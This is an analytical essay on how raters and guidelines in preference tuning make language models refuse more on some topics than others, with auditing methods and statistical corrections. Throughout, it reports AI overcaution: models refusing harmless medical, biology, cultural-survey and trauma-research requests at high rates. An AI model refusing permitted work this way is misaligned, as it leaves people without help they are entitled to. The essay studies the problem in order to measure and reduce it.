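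Finally, people who did not know how each model was trained would count refusals and hedged answers to new prompts on both topics. The prompts should include some dangerous requests, to test whether a more cautious model also became safer. If the models trained on nurses' and non-nurses' ratings differed on painkillers under the ordinary guidelines but not under the longer ones, that would suggest that a specific instruction can override the effect of who the raters are.

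The full design would need 800 raters. If each made 100 comparisons on each of two topics, the 160,000 labels would cost at least $160,000 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label. A pilot with AI raters of known strictness might cost under $1,600. Researchers could also take an existing dataset and reverse a known share of the choices on one topic. Either method would show how much of the unevenness in ratings carries over to a model's refusals, but measuring how uneven people's ratings are would still require human raters.

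## Refusal rates by topic in released models

Anyone who can send prompts to a released model can measure how often it refuses on each topic, without knowing who its raters were. But the choice of prompts and the rule for counting refusals can create or hide a gap in the measured refusal rates between topics.

### Measuring a gap between two topics

Suppose an auditor writes 200 harmless questions about drug doses and gives each a twin about household pests, with the same wording except for the subject. The model refuses 24 of the drug questions and 8 of the pest questions. That is 12% against 4%, a gap of 8 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

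√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 200) = 0.027,

which gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 13 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be quite small or quite large. (The formula ignores the pairing, which would usually narrow the interval a little.)

Writing new questions improves the precision of a refusal test more than repeating old ones, because a model tends to refuse the same questions each time. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that precision depended on the number of different requests, not the number of repeats.

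Comparing many topics at once requires far more prompts. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 models on 44 topics, with ten unsafe requests per topic. If a model refuses none of the ten requests on a topic, its true refusal rate there could still be as high as 28%. The 44 topics also form 946 pairs, and about 47 of these would show a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold by chance, even if the model treated every topic alike.

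The kind of request can affect refusals more than its topic does, so comparisons between topics need to match the kind of request. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of them every time. If an auditor's drug questions mostly ask for instructions and the pest questions mostly ask for explanations, the gap in refusal rates may be due entirely to that difference.

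The auditor also needs a measure of risk that doesn't come from the raters. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) based their measure on public databases and government lists of dangerous organisms. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The task is the same within each set, but the target is a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, such as the one that causes tuberculosis, or one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. Risk therefore varies within a single field. A test for topic-specific caution would need to compare different topics at the same level of risk, but it could also use outside lists to set that level.

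### What current models refuse

XSTest, a classic test of over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts in ten categories that resemble unsafe ones. *OR-Bench* (2024), another classic test, has 80,000 prompts, made by rewriting toxic requests and keeping the versions that an automatic moderator judged safe. An early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49% of them and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. In August 2026, Jordan ran six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on prompts from ten public tests and found that they now refuse few of the prompts in the classic over-refusal sets.

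*OR-Bench* also has a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Its mix of topics therefore reflects which topics the models of 2024 were cautious about. A model may refuse many prompts from one category only because the subset contains more prompts from that category.

Models now almost never refuse general medical questions outright, and the remaining refusals vary by language, model and topic. Among the four models in *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused most often, at 0.44% overall. It refused no questions in English or German, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health, and only two models refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from people writing as clinicians. Claude Fable 5 refused three, all about diseases such as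 Alzheimer's.

Yet Fable 5 refused nearly every question on one of the biomedical benchmarks described earlier. "Medicine" is too broad a topic for an audit, because a model can answer almost everyone who asks about mental health and still refuse most questions that sound like laboratory biology.

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on protein design prompts in May 2026 and found refusal rates from below 1% to about 95%. To measure how well each model distinguished dangerous prompts from harmless ones, they subtracted its refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its rate on the most dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 79 percentage points, though six models refused more often overall. The difference for Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% smaller than for earlier versions. Its refusal rate on the dangerous prompts had not improved, so the change must have come from refusing more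 of the harmless ones.

Political and social subjects show a different pattern. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 issues. The task and the encyclopedic tone stayed the same for every issue, which makes the topics easier to compare. GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek's chatbot and OpenAI's separate moderation filter rejected between 1.2% and 3.9% of the texts on average, but the subjects they rejected changed over time. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September, both without an announcement from OpenAI.

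*Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that two of Meta's Llama models refused most often on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely on climate, healthcare or gun control. Gun control is nearly as divisive as abortion in the United States, so controversy alone doesn't explain why the models refused more on some topics than on others.

### When an answer counts as a refusal

A model's refusal rate can differ severalfold depending on how refusals are counted. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), three simulated users asked models for their opinions on each of 38 topics. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of the conversations, but it refused all three users on only three topics, so its rate was 7.9% when a topic counted as refused only if all three users were refused. When the users argued with the models instead, the models almost never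 refused.

Models refused the protein design prompts 30% of the time, or 47% if partial answers and empty replies also count as refusals. Partial and evasive answers made up 18% of replies to the harmless prompts and 13.5% of replies to the most dangerous ones. Counting only outright refusals therefore misses more caution on the harmless prompts than on the most dangerous ones.

Auditors rarely read every answer, so they need an automatic way to detect refusals. The simplest detectors search for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Xie and colleagues compared detectors with more than 7,000 human labels. Agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.37 for phrase matching and about 0.81 for small language models trained for the task.

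Even a correctly detected refusal may not be caused by the topic. In the first run by Dai and colleagues, text length was the stated reason for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals. If Wikipedia has longer articles on war than on school meals, refusals due to length would look like caution about war. The researchers later shortened the rejected texts, tried again, and counted only the refusals that persisted.

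The clearest measurement of detector error comes from *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, in which Zahraei, Tur and colleagues asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in the Middle East and North Africa. Some questions were bland, such as how important family is, and 29 concerned subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence. A phrase search and a small language model labeled the refusals. Three people then read 500 responses labeled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a real answer. A rule-based screen, which the researchers checked against the human labels, found real answers in 36.5% of all 218,901 labeled refusals.

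Many of these answers began with a disclaimer, for example that the model had no survey data, and then gave a number anyway. The errors fell very unevenly across models:

| Models | Extra refusals on sensitive questions | After correcting the labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 26, on average | 7.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 27.3 points | 11.6 points |
| FANAR-1.9B | 20.5 points | 1.9 points |

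The average barely changed, so sensitive questions did attract more refusals. But an auditor who tested only FANAR-1.9B would have reported a large gap caused almost entirely by detector error.

The same error can create a false gap between topics within one model. Suppose a model never refuses, but hedges in 40% of its answers about drugs and 5% of its answers about pests. If the detector mistakes a fifth of the hedged answers for refusals, the audit will report refusal rates of 8% and 1%. People should therefore check a sample of labels from every topic and every model, because the error rate in a pooled sample can be low even when the detector often fails on one topic or model.

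### Who appears to be asking

A persona in the prompt, such as "You are a Muslim woman", can also trigger refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models 15 personas that varied in gender, race, religion or disability, then asked them to do three harmless tasks. The models refused 14.7% of the time when asked how offensive a text was, 5.6% when asked how polite it was, and 1.4% when asked whether one sentence followed from another, a question of pure logic.

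Refusal rates also varied with the persona. On average, the models refused in 14.7% of cases with a Black persona, 12.3% with a White one and 4.2% with an able-bodied one. But the rates varied much more between models. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of requests and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. The newer Llama and Qwen models hardly refused with any persona, although Google's second generation of Gemma models refused more than its first. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research probably overestimated the effect of personas.

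Part of the remaining effect may come from the detector, which counted any reply that opened with words such as "as an AI" as a refusal. Zahraei and colleagues found that models told to play a resident of a country sometimes answered as an AI assistant instead, but still gave the number requested. Persona prompts would produce more such replies than plain prompts, and a phrase search would count them all as refusals.

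In *Framing the Narrative*, the persona was a short biography of the user. Llama 3.1 8B refused conservative users 34.6% of the time, 1.6 times as often as liberal users, and it refused conservative users more often on every topic. It refused users with no stated ideology 33.3% of the time, so a liberal biography seems to have lowered this model's refusals more than a conservative one raised them. An audit without a persona measures only one point in this range, and the model may treat real users differently.

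### What users want refused

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans put ambiguous requests to a chatbot while playing a person with a harmless or a malicious motive. The requests involved offensive language, dangerous subjects, false information or privacy. Participants liked full answers best whichever motive they had been given, so asking users may not settle which refusals are excessive. A vague answer without usable details more than halved the bad impression that a flat refusal left.

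Participants' views of what was appropriate also followed what the chatbot had done, even after the researchers controlled for motive. If a model's behavior shapes people's views of what it should refuse, those views are a poor independent standard for auditing it. The participants were also role-playing, and someone with a real grievance or fear might judge differently.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) offers similar evidence. It studied refusals due to missing knowledge rather than danger, and found that users may prefer even a wrong answer to none. Ratings from ordinary users might therefore push a model toward answering, while paid raters with safety guidelines push it toward refusing. But when Zheng and colleagues scored the same kinds of answer with six reward models, several ranked the vague refusal last, although participants preferred it to other refusals. Either the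 raters behind those reward models had different preferences from the participants, or the models had learned a preference that neither group held.

### Policy, words, training data or raters?

Company policy is the best documented cause of uneven refusal rates across topics. Xie and colleagues found that most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused to give advice on adult subjects, whereas GPT-4o mostly gave it but still refused every request to write explicit sexual content. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, had made the same distinction in May 2024. Strict raters alone would be unlikely to produce opposite results on two such similar topics in a way that matches a published rule. However, policy often reaches a model through the guidelines that raters follow, so raters may still have been the route.

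Policy can also cause refusals without involving the raters. DeepSeek often returns an error code where another model would write a refusal, and it rejects politically sensitive Chinese topics at high rates, as one would expect from Chinese rules on generated content. In the protein design test, 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models had the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues attribute this to the service through which users reach the models rather than the models themselves. A filter outside the model may have had its own raters, but the chatbot's preference data would contain no information about them.

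The sudden changes that Dai and colleagues recorded also look like the result of new rules, new filters or silent updates. Ratings collected before GPT-4.1's release can't explain why it became stricter about Israel the following August. The researchers suggest links to the war in Gaza and to a Texas bill on abortion pills, but their only evidence is the timing.

Models may also refuse requests because they contain words that merely look dangerous. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked language models to find themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models refused 44% of requests on average, even though the prompts explained the research. They almost always refused passages in African American English, above all those with one racial slur. The models seem to have reacted to the survivors' vocabulary, possibly because raters were biased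 against the dialect. An auditor can test the influence of words by changing the vocabulary while keeping the meaning, for example by asking how much morphine is too much instead of what the lethal dose is.

Kim and Kim provide the best evidence for a third cause, the wording of refusals in the training data. Moving the stock apology from the beginning of the training refusals to the end raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with one set of harmless but alarming requests from 39% to 60%. With the apology removed, the model complied with 66% of these requests if the training refusals gave vague reasons and 80% if they named the act that made the request harmful. Every version of the training data contained refusals of the same requests, so a difference in strictness can't explain these results. Wording would make caution uneven only if stock apologies were more common on some topics than on others.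 That seems likely, but Kim and Kim did not break their results down by topic.

The evidence for rater effects is more indirect. Zahraei and colleagues tested some open models after each stage of training. When OLMo 3 32B played a resident of a country, it refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after learning from written examples, 18.6% after preference tuning with DPO, and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The first rise came at the stage that uses preferences, as expected if raters had an effect. But the larger rise came in the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check and doesn't directly use raters' preferences. The preferences used in DPO may also have come from AI raters, as some did for Tülu 3.

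Ignorance is a less likely explanation for these refusals. The researchers measured the probabilities that a model gave to each possible survey answer at the point where it refused. On the sensitive questions, these matched the views of people in the country slightly better than the answers that models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). They call this an "alignment veto", meaning that the model has formed an answer but training blocks it. However, the comparison is between different sets of cases, and the difference in average match disappeared on a wider set of 222 questions. Stronger evidence is that the researchers could raise refusals from 0% to 100% by adjusting one direction in a model's internal activity, and that at the low end the model gave the answer it had previously refused to give. This shows that training can create a mechanism that turns refusals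 on or off, but not who or what decided which topics would trigger it.

### How far an outside audit can go

An auditor can rule out some causes of refusals by rewording prompts to test for trigger words, checking for error codes that can expose a filter, and running open models without the company's filters or standing instructions (system prompts). When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on 36 of their requests, refusal rates changed by at most 7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for the three others.

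Asking a model why it refused is less helpful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and found that most models usually gave ethical reasons for refusing and seldom mentioned company rules. But a model learns such explanations in training, just as it learns when to refuse. GPT-4.1 gave the length of a text as its reason for many refusals, yet it repeated longer texts.

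Suppose an auditor has ruled out filters, trigger words and system prompts as causes, and the model still refuses 12% of harmless drug questions and 4% of the matched pest questions. One developer could have produced these rates by hiring raters who worry about overdoses, and another by adding a sentence about medication to the guidelines for ordinary raters. Both models would behave identically, so asking more questions would measure the gap more precisely without revealing its cause. To find the cause, the auditor would need to know who made each comparison and which version of the guidelines they followed.

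## Statistical corrections for the rater pool and the guidelines

A developer with records of who made each comparison, and under which guidelines, can use them both to find the cause of uneven caution and to change how much each comparison counts before training a model. The methods below are in roughly the order a developer would use them.

### Records and random assignment

For each comparison, the developer should store the rater's ID, the topic of the prompt, the version of the guidelines and the date. This takes almost no effort, and nobody can reconstruct the information later.

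Ratings can mislead when the raters change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked throughout, and a stricter one joined in May and scored about half of each later batch. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but it rose by 0.102 after adjusting for who had scored each recording. The first reviewer's scores alone, which need no such adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month. The agent had been improving, but the stricter reviewer's arrival had hidden it. In safety work, the same mistake could make a model's answers about drugs look more dangerous when only the raters had changed.

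Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewers' effect on the scores from the agent's because both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches. They recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater the same across all batches. They also advise treating each new version of an AI rater as a new rater.

If every rater scores every item, differences in strictness cancel out without statistical correction. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative teams, four raters each scored all 148 submissions. Their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but correcting for strictness left the team scores unchanged. Having every rater score 100,000 comparisons would be too expensive, but a developer could do it for a few hundred.

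Randomly assigning questions to raters prevents one rater from getting all the dangerous ones, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative rater pool or for guidelines that bias every rater in the same direction.

### Weighting the pool

Post-stratification adjusts for differences in make-up between the rater pool and a chosen population. It weights each rater by their group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the pool.

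In the earlier example, group 1 gave risk a weight of 1 and group 2 gave it a weight of 4 on drug doses. Suppose each group supplies half of the pool but the target population is 70% group 1:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the target population | 70% | 30% |
| Weight | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Picks the helpful answer about drugs | 73.1% | 11.9% |

With these weights, the helpful answer wins 54.8% of comparisons instead of 42.5%, and the reward gap moves from −0.30 to +0.19. A real 70/30 pool would have given the same result. The gap on household pests stays at +1 because the groups agree on that topic. A single weight per rater can therefore correct several topics at once, even if a group is strict on one and relaxed on another.

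Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because some raters now count more than others. The effective sample size, as a share of the original, is

(sum of the weights)² / (number of raters × sum of the squared weights).

Here that is 1 / 1.16, or 86%, so 50 raters give about as much information as 43 equally weighted ones. The loss grows quickly as a group becomes scarcer. If group 1 made up only 10% of the pool, its weight would be 7 and group 2's would be 0.33. The effective sample would fall to 20% of the pool, and the result would depend largely on the five raters in group 1.

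In training, the developer can multiply each comparison's contribution by its rater's weight. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, instead copy labels from underrepresented groups. The number of copies must be whole, and weights of 1.4 and 0.6 both round to 1, so the developer would have to scale them up first. Multiplying by five gives seven copies of each comparison from group 1 and three of each from group 2.

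The method was tested in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets. Half of the simulated raters were strict, meaning more likely to flag a tweet, and half were lenient, meaning less likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. One dataset had six labels per tweet from each type. Another had six from the lenient type and only three from the strict type, and the correction duplicated those three. For offensive language, the classifier trained with the correction estimated the share of people who would flag a tweet about as well as the one trained on balanced labels. Without the correction, the estimates got worse as the difference between the two types grew.

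The classifiers were about equally accurate at yes-or-no decisions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed both the problem and the improvement. Hate speech was much rarer in the data, and the correction helped there only on tweets that the original raters had disagreed about. The simulation also favored the method, because group membership was the only systematic difference between the people in it.

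The main difficulty with real raters is finding characteristics that predict how they rate. Weighting by age and gender doesn't correct for strictness if strictness depends on beliefs that nobody recorded. When Sana and colleagues weighted PRISM's raters to resemble US adults, the resulting model beat the unweighted one in only 52.0% of comparisons.

Weighting also can't bring back the opinions of people who turned the job down because the material upset them.

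### Adjusting single ratings for severity

Some projects collect scores for single answers, which partly reflect how harsh each rater is in general. A Rasch model can estimate and remove that harshness. In the earlier example, Ann scored the helpful answer about morphine 4 and the refusal 3, while Ben scored them 1 and 0. Adding 3 to all of Ben's scores puts them on Ann's scale, and a developer could then safely pair one of his scores with one of hers.

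Carla scored the helpful answer 1 and the refusal 3. Her average is 1.5 points below Ann's, so the same kind of adjustment would raise her scores to 2.5 and 4.5, and she would still prefer the refusal by 2 points. Severity adjustment therefore corrects for harshness like Ben's, which would have canceled in a direct comparison anyway, but leaves the strictness like Carla's that affects preference tuning.

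A single adjustment per rater can also be too crude. The stricter reviewer in Zhang and Esposito's study scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than the other on delays in the conversation, but only 0.13 lower on its structure. But he was more lenient about critical failures, flagging 2.2 percentage points fewer recordings from the same batches. The two reviewers mostly agreed about whether something had happened, such as the video freezing, and disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long a pause was too long. A developer should therefore estimate each rater's severity separately for each question and topic, as far as the data allow.

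The evidence is mixed on whether adjustment changes practical conclusions. Correcting for the reviewers clearly mattered in the interview study. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalyzed 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries for OpenAI. In the raw averages, two systems trained without human feedback led the other models. After a Rasch adjustment, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and above the summaries written by people.

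That reversal is surprising, because most raters had scored all 19 systems' summaries of each article they worked on. A harsh rater would have lowered every system's average, which should have left the order largely intact. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each system, because they could not estimate a single model for all the systems from the data. Each fit may have its own zero point, so comparing scores across systems is risky. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

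Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity would change which language models looked like the best essay markers. Some models next to each other in the ranking swapped places, but randomly shuffled corrections produced swaps at least as large. This is less surprising given that a model can rank essays well however harshly it marks them.

### Adding the rater to the Bradley–Terry model

For comparisons, the natural step is to add rater terms to the Bradley–Terry model. A hierarchical version gives each rater separate parameters but assumes they come from a common distribution. Whether the model can capture strictness depends on the choice of these parameters.

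Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, used an offset and a slope:

log odds of choosing A over B = offset + slope × (value of A − value of B).

Eight psychiatrists scored five possible answers to each of 57 ambiguous questions, such as whether to admit a patient. Lamparth and colleagues converted the scores into comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with rater terms. The question author's preferred answer always ranked in the top three with this model, but sometimes ranked last with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Rater terms can therefore reduce noise, although the researchers acknowledge that this was not an ideal test.

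Neither the offset nor the slope represents strictness about drugs. The offset favors whichever answer is listed first, so it captures a lean toward refusals only if the refusal is always in the same position. A positive slope makes a preference stronger or weaker but cannot reverse it. If the helpful answer about morphine is worth 1 logit more than the refusal, a slope of 2 turns the gap into +2 and a slope of 0.5 turns it into +0.5. Carla's gap of −2 would require a negative slope, which would also imply that she prefers the worse answer on every other subject.

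A term for the rater's reliability can do harm here. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that a rater sometimes judges properly and sometimes guesses at random. The method is meant for careless or inattentive raters. But suppose most of the pool is like Ann, who picks the helpful answer 73.1% of the time. Under this model, even someone who always guesses would pick it half the time. Carla picks it only 11.9% of the time, so the model can at best treat her drug comparisons as pure guesswork. It would then give them little weight, even though she is a nurse with a firm and consistent view.

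Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a more suitable model. It was developed for cases such as hiring, in which some evaluators favor men or women. Each evaluator has a coefficient that raises or lowers the perceived score of everyone in one group, and it cancels when both candidates belong to the same group. For caution, the two groups are answers that refuse and answers that don't:

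log odds of choosing A over B = value of A − value of B + lean × (refusal A − refusal B).

"Refusal A" is 1 if answer A refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and "Refusal B" is defined the same way for answer B. Each rater has a separate lean for each topic. If Ann's lean on drug questions is 0, Carla's is 3, and Carla's lean changes the gap from +1 to −2. Her lean on pests is 0, so the model doesn't correct her choices on that topic. Hedged answers could have their own coefficient.

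In simulations with biases of up to 5 logits in either direction, the method estimated each rater's bias with a typical error of about half a logit or less. It also recovered the true ranking much better than methods that ignored the bias. In real comparisons of faces by age, it identified people who often misjudged men's ages relative to women's. Ferrara did not test it on chatbot answers. A half-logit error for one rater would be large compared with the reward gaps of −0.30 and +0.19, though errors for different raters would partly average out.

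*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) extends the idea by letting each person weight every measured feature of an answer differently. Refusing a medical question could be one such feature. The paper studies whether one model can infer a new person's weights from a few comparisons.

Estimating a lean requires pairs in which only one answer refuses, and these are scarce on topics that the starting model rarely refuses.

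### Shrinking uncertain estimates

Most raters will have made few comparisons on any one topic, so their estimated leans will be noisy. Shrinkage pulls each estimate toward the average, and pulls hardest on those with the least data behind them. In a simple case, the developer multiplies a rater's deviation from the average by

n / (n + k),

where n is the number of comparisons. The variance ratio k is the noise in a single comparison divided by the true variation between raters.

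Suppose that after 20 comparisons, a rater seems to lean toward refusals on drug questions by 0.5 logits more than average, and k is 30. The multiplier is 20 / 50, or 0.4, so the estimate shrinks to 0.2. With 200 comparisons, the estimate would shrink only to 0.43. A k of 30 is plausible if raters' true leans have a standard deviation of about 0.37 logits, since one comparison between evenly matched answers has a variance of about 4.

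*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tested shrinkage on the scores that 1,394 people gave to chatbot answers in PRISM. The method uses an offset and a slope to adjust a reward model's output to each rater's use of the scale. Compared with one adjustment for everybody, it reduced the error in predicting people's other scores by 8.6%, while separate adjustments without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0%. On harm ratings in PluriHarms, shrinkage reduced the error by 9.7%.

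Most of this improvement probably doesn't matter for preference tuning. In PRISM, shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, but offsets only reflect that some people give higher scores than others. Raj proves that the method cannot change which of two answers a rater is predicted to score higher if the rater's slope is positive. As the proof implies, the share of choices predicted correctly stayed at 68.3%. To correct caution, shrinkage would have to act on a coefficient for refusals, like the one in Ferrara's model.

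Raj found that of six recorded characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender was clearly related to people's offsets, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. Weighting by these traits (post-stratification) would therefore remove little of the difference in how people used the scale.

The method can make estimates worse for unusual raters. With about three ratings per person, it did worse than a common adjustment, and it began to help at five. In the main test, it helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%. If people from a minority group have made fewer comparisons, shrinkage will pull their estimates furthest toward the majority. Rare topics have the same problem. A rater with 400 comparisons on ordinary subjects and 20 on drugs would keep 93% of any estimated deviation on ordinary subjects but only 40% on drugs, even though the rare topic may be the one that worries the developer.

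### Keeping the disagreement

Developers who collect several judgments of the same pair often keep only the majority's choice, which discards disagreement and can exaggerate a small lead. In the 50/50 pool, the helpful answer about drugs wins 42.5% of individual comparisons but only 38.8% of majority votes among three randomly chosen raters, so the reward gap widens from −0.30 to −0.45. With even starting odds and a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the model would answer about 1% of drug questions instead of about 5%.

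A soft label avoids this by recording the share of raters who chose each answer. The reward model learns to predict 42.5% instead of treating the refusal as the only right choice. Training on every rater's choice separately gives the same result if each pair has the same number of raters. The probabilities that Lamparth and colleagues calculated from the psychiatrists' judgments could also serve as soft labels. But if the rater pool is skewed, the soft labels will be too, so the developer has to weight the raters before calculating the shares.

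The developer could also model the groups separately. A group-aware reward model would learn a gap of +1 for group 1 and −2 for group 2. The developer could then combine the two gaps in any proportion and change that proportion later without collecting new comparisons. However, each group's estimate would rely on less data.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested a related system that predicts individual ratings by sending each text through different parts of a neural network depending on the rater's demographics. It did especially well on datasets about toxicity, offensiveness and communication between doctors and patients. On the 350 DICES conversations, a fine-tuned Llama model did better. Xu and colleagues say this was because demographics had little influence on those ratings, so the specialized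 parts had little to learn.

The DICES result is the most relevant one for chatbot safety, and it suggests that demographic groups may be the wrong ones to model. Groups based on how people rate might work better. However, the raters in the DICES training and test data overlapped by 85%, so the test is weak evidence of how well the system would work for new raters.

### When every rater has the same bias

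None of these methods can detect a bias that all the raters share. In Ferrara's model, adding 1 to both every rater's lean and the value of every non-refusing answer does not change the predicted choices. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the data whether the raters are too cautious or the answers are worse than they seem.

Reweighting the rater pool can leave much of a guideline's effect in place, as the medication guideline from the earlier example shows. Suppose the extra line raises every rater's weight on risk by 2 for drug questions. Group 1 then picks the helpful answer 26.9% of the time, and group 2 picks it 1.8% of the time. In the 50/50 pool, the reward gap is −1.79. Reweighting the pool to 70/30 changes the gap to −1.43, still far from the +0.19 that the 70/30 pool gave without the extra line.

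The developer can measure the effect of a line in the guidelines by giving it to a random half of the raters. By adding a term for the guideline version to the Bradley–Terry model, the developer can then calculate the reward that either version would have produced.

Detecting small effects requires many raters. Suppose 25 people use each version of the guidelines and make 100 drug comparisons each, with a correlation of 0.10 between choices made by the same person. The difference between the versions then has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A shift from 73% to 27%, as in the earlier example, would be obvious, but a shift of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 410 people per version. Having each person use both versions would require fewer raters, but people who have read a warning about medication can't forget it when they switch.

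Randomly assigning raters to two versions of the guidelines can show how a sentence affects their choices, but not whether they should choose that way. It also can't show the effect of anything the two versions share. To assess either, the developer needs a standard that does not come from the raters.

One correction is to anchor the scale to human ratings, as Sachdeva and Boudol did when they placed language models on a hate speech scale. They also built a second scale from the models' ratings alone. The comments fell in much the same order on both scales, with a correlation of 0.92. A developer who had only the models' ratings could have trusted the second scale and missed that the models apparently had a much higher threshold than people for labeling a comment as dehumanizing or as a call for violence or genocide.

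For chatbot answers, poison specialists who had not read the guidelines could judge a few hundred pairs that the raters had also compared. If the raters chose refusals much more often than the specialists on drug questions, but not on pest questions, the difference would estimate the shared shift. Anchoring replaces the raters' standard with that of the specialists, who might be overcautious too.

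Records of what happens to users can provide another check. Zhang and Esposito found that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. This evidence didn't depend on the reviewers, and it supported their conclusion that the agent had improved. They warn that people's readiness to complain can also change. Complaints would be a one-sided measure of caution, because a user is more likely to report an annoying refusal than a dangerous answer that seemed helpful.

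Rating the same 200 pairs again every few months, as with new versions of AI raters, can at least show whether the raters or their instructions have changed.

### Retraining and testing again

A corrected reward gap only predicts how the finished model will behave. To test this, the developer has to train two models from the same starting point, one on the original data and one on the corrected data, and compare their refusals on each topic. The test questions should include topics the correction was not meant to affect, because changing how the reward model scores answers about medicine may also change how it scores answers about household chemicals. They should also include dangerous requests, since a correction that reduces caution about harmless questions may also reduce caution about dangerous ones.

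The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on held-out choices, can wrongly count against a correction. In the 50/50 pool, raters prefer the refusal to the helpful answer about drugs 57.5% of the time, so the original reward model, which favors the refusal, would predict 57.5% of held-out choices correctly. The weighted model, which favors the helpful answer, would predict only 42.5% correctly. If the developer weighted the test data the same way as the training data, the weighted model would score 54.8% and the original 45.2%.

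Raj did retrain chat models after a correction, using the adjusted rewards to relabel pairs of answers and then training new models on those pairs with DPO. For raters outside the training data, the share of choices that the models predicted correctly rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points over seven runs with a Mistral model, and by 8.8 points in a single run with a Llama model. This is good evidence that adjusting for raters can alter what a model learns. But Raj measured agreement with people's choices, not refusals, so the models could have become more cautious on one topic and less on another without this measure showing it.

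The final test also needs enough questions to detect a change in refusals. With 200 harmless drug questions, a fall from 12% to 8% would be within the margin of error, but 1,000 would probably be enough to detect it.

### Whose caution counts?

The most serious objection to these methods is that anyone using them must first decide whose caution is right. Weighting the pool 70/30 makes the model answer more drug questions only because someone decided that group 1 should count for 70%. If group 2 consists of nurses who have seen overdoses, the correction may have given less weight to the best judgment in the data.

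Researchers who use similar mathematics disagree about whether differences between raters are bias or legitimate judgment. Ferrara treats an evaluator's lean as a bias that hides the true ranking. Lamparth and colleagues assume that most differences between their psychiatrists are legitimate, and that an expert who rates more strictly may have stricter professional standards. They deliberately limited how far their model could explain such differences away.

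A Bradley–Terry model with a coefficient for refusals makes the problem especially clear. It estimates that group 2 leans toward refusals by 3 logits more than group 1 on drug questions, but it doesn't determine whose lean should count as zero. That choice alone can produce almost any model:

| Lean that counts as zero | Reward gap on drug questions | Questions answered (β = 0.1, even starting odds) |
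|---|---|---|
| Group 1's | +1.00 | nearly all |
| The average of a 70/30 population | +0.10 | 73% |
| The average of the 50/50 pool | −0.50 | under 1% |
| Group 2's | −2.00 | almost none |

The usual reply is that an uncorrected reward model also weights the groups, in proportion to the number of comparisons each happened to make, which may depend on who applied for the job and who worked fastest. To make a correction, the developer must at least write the weights down, so that other people can see them and object.

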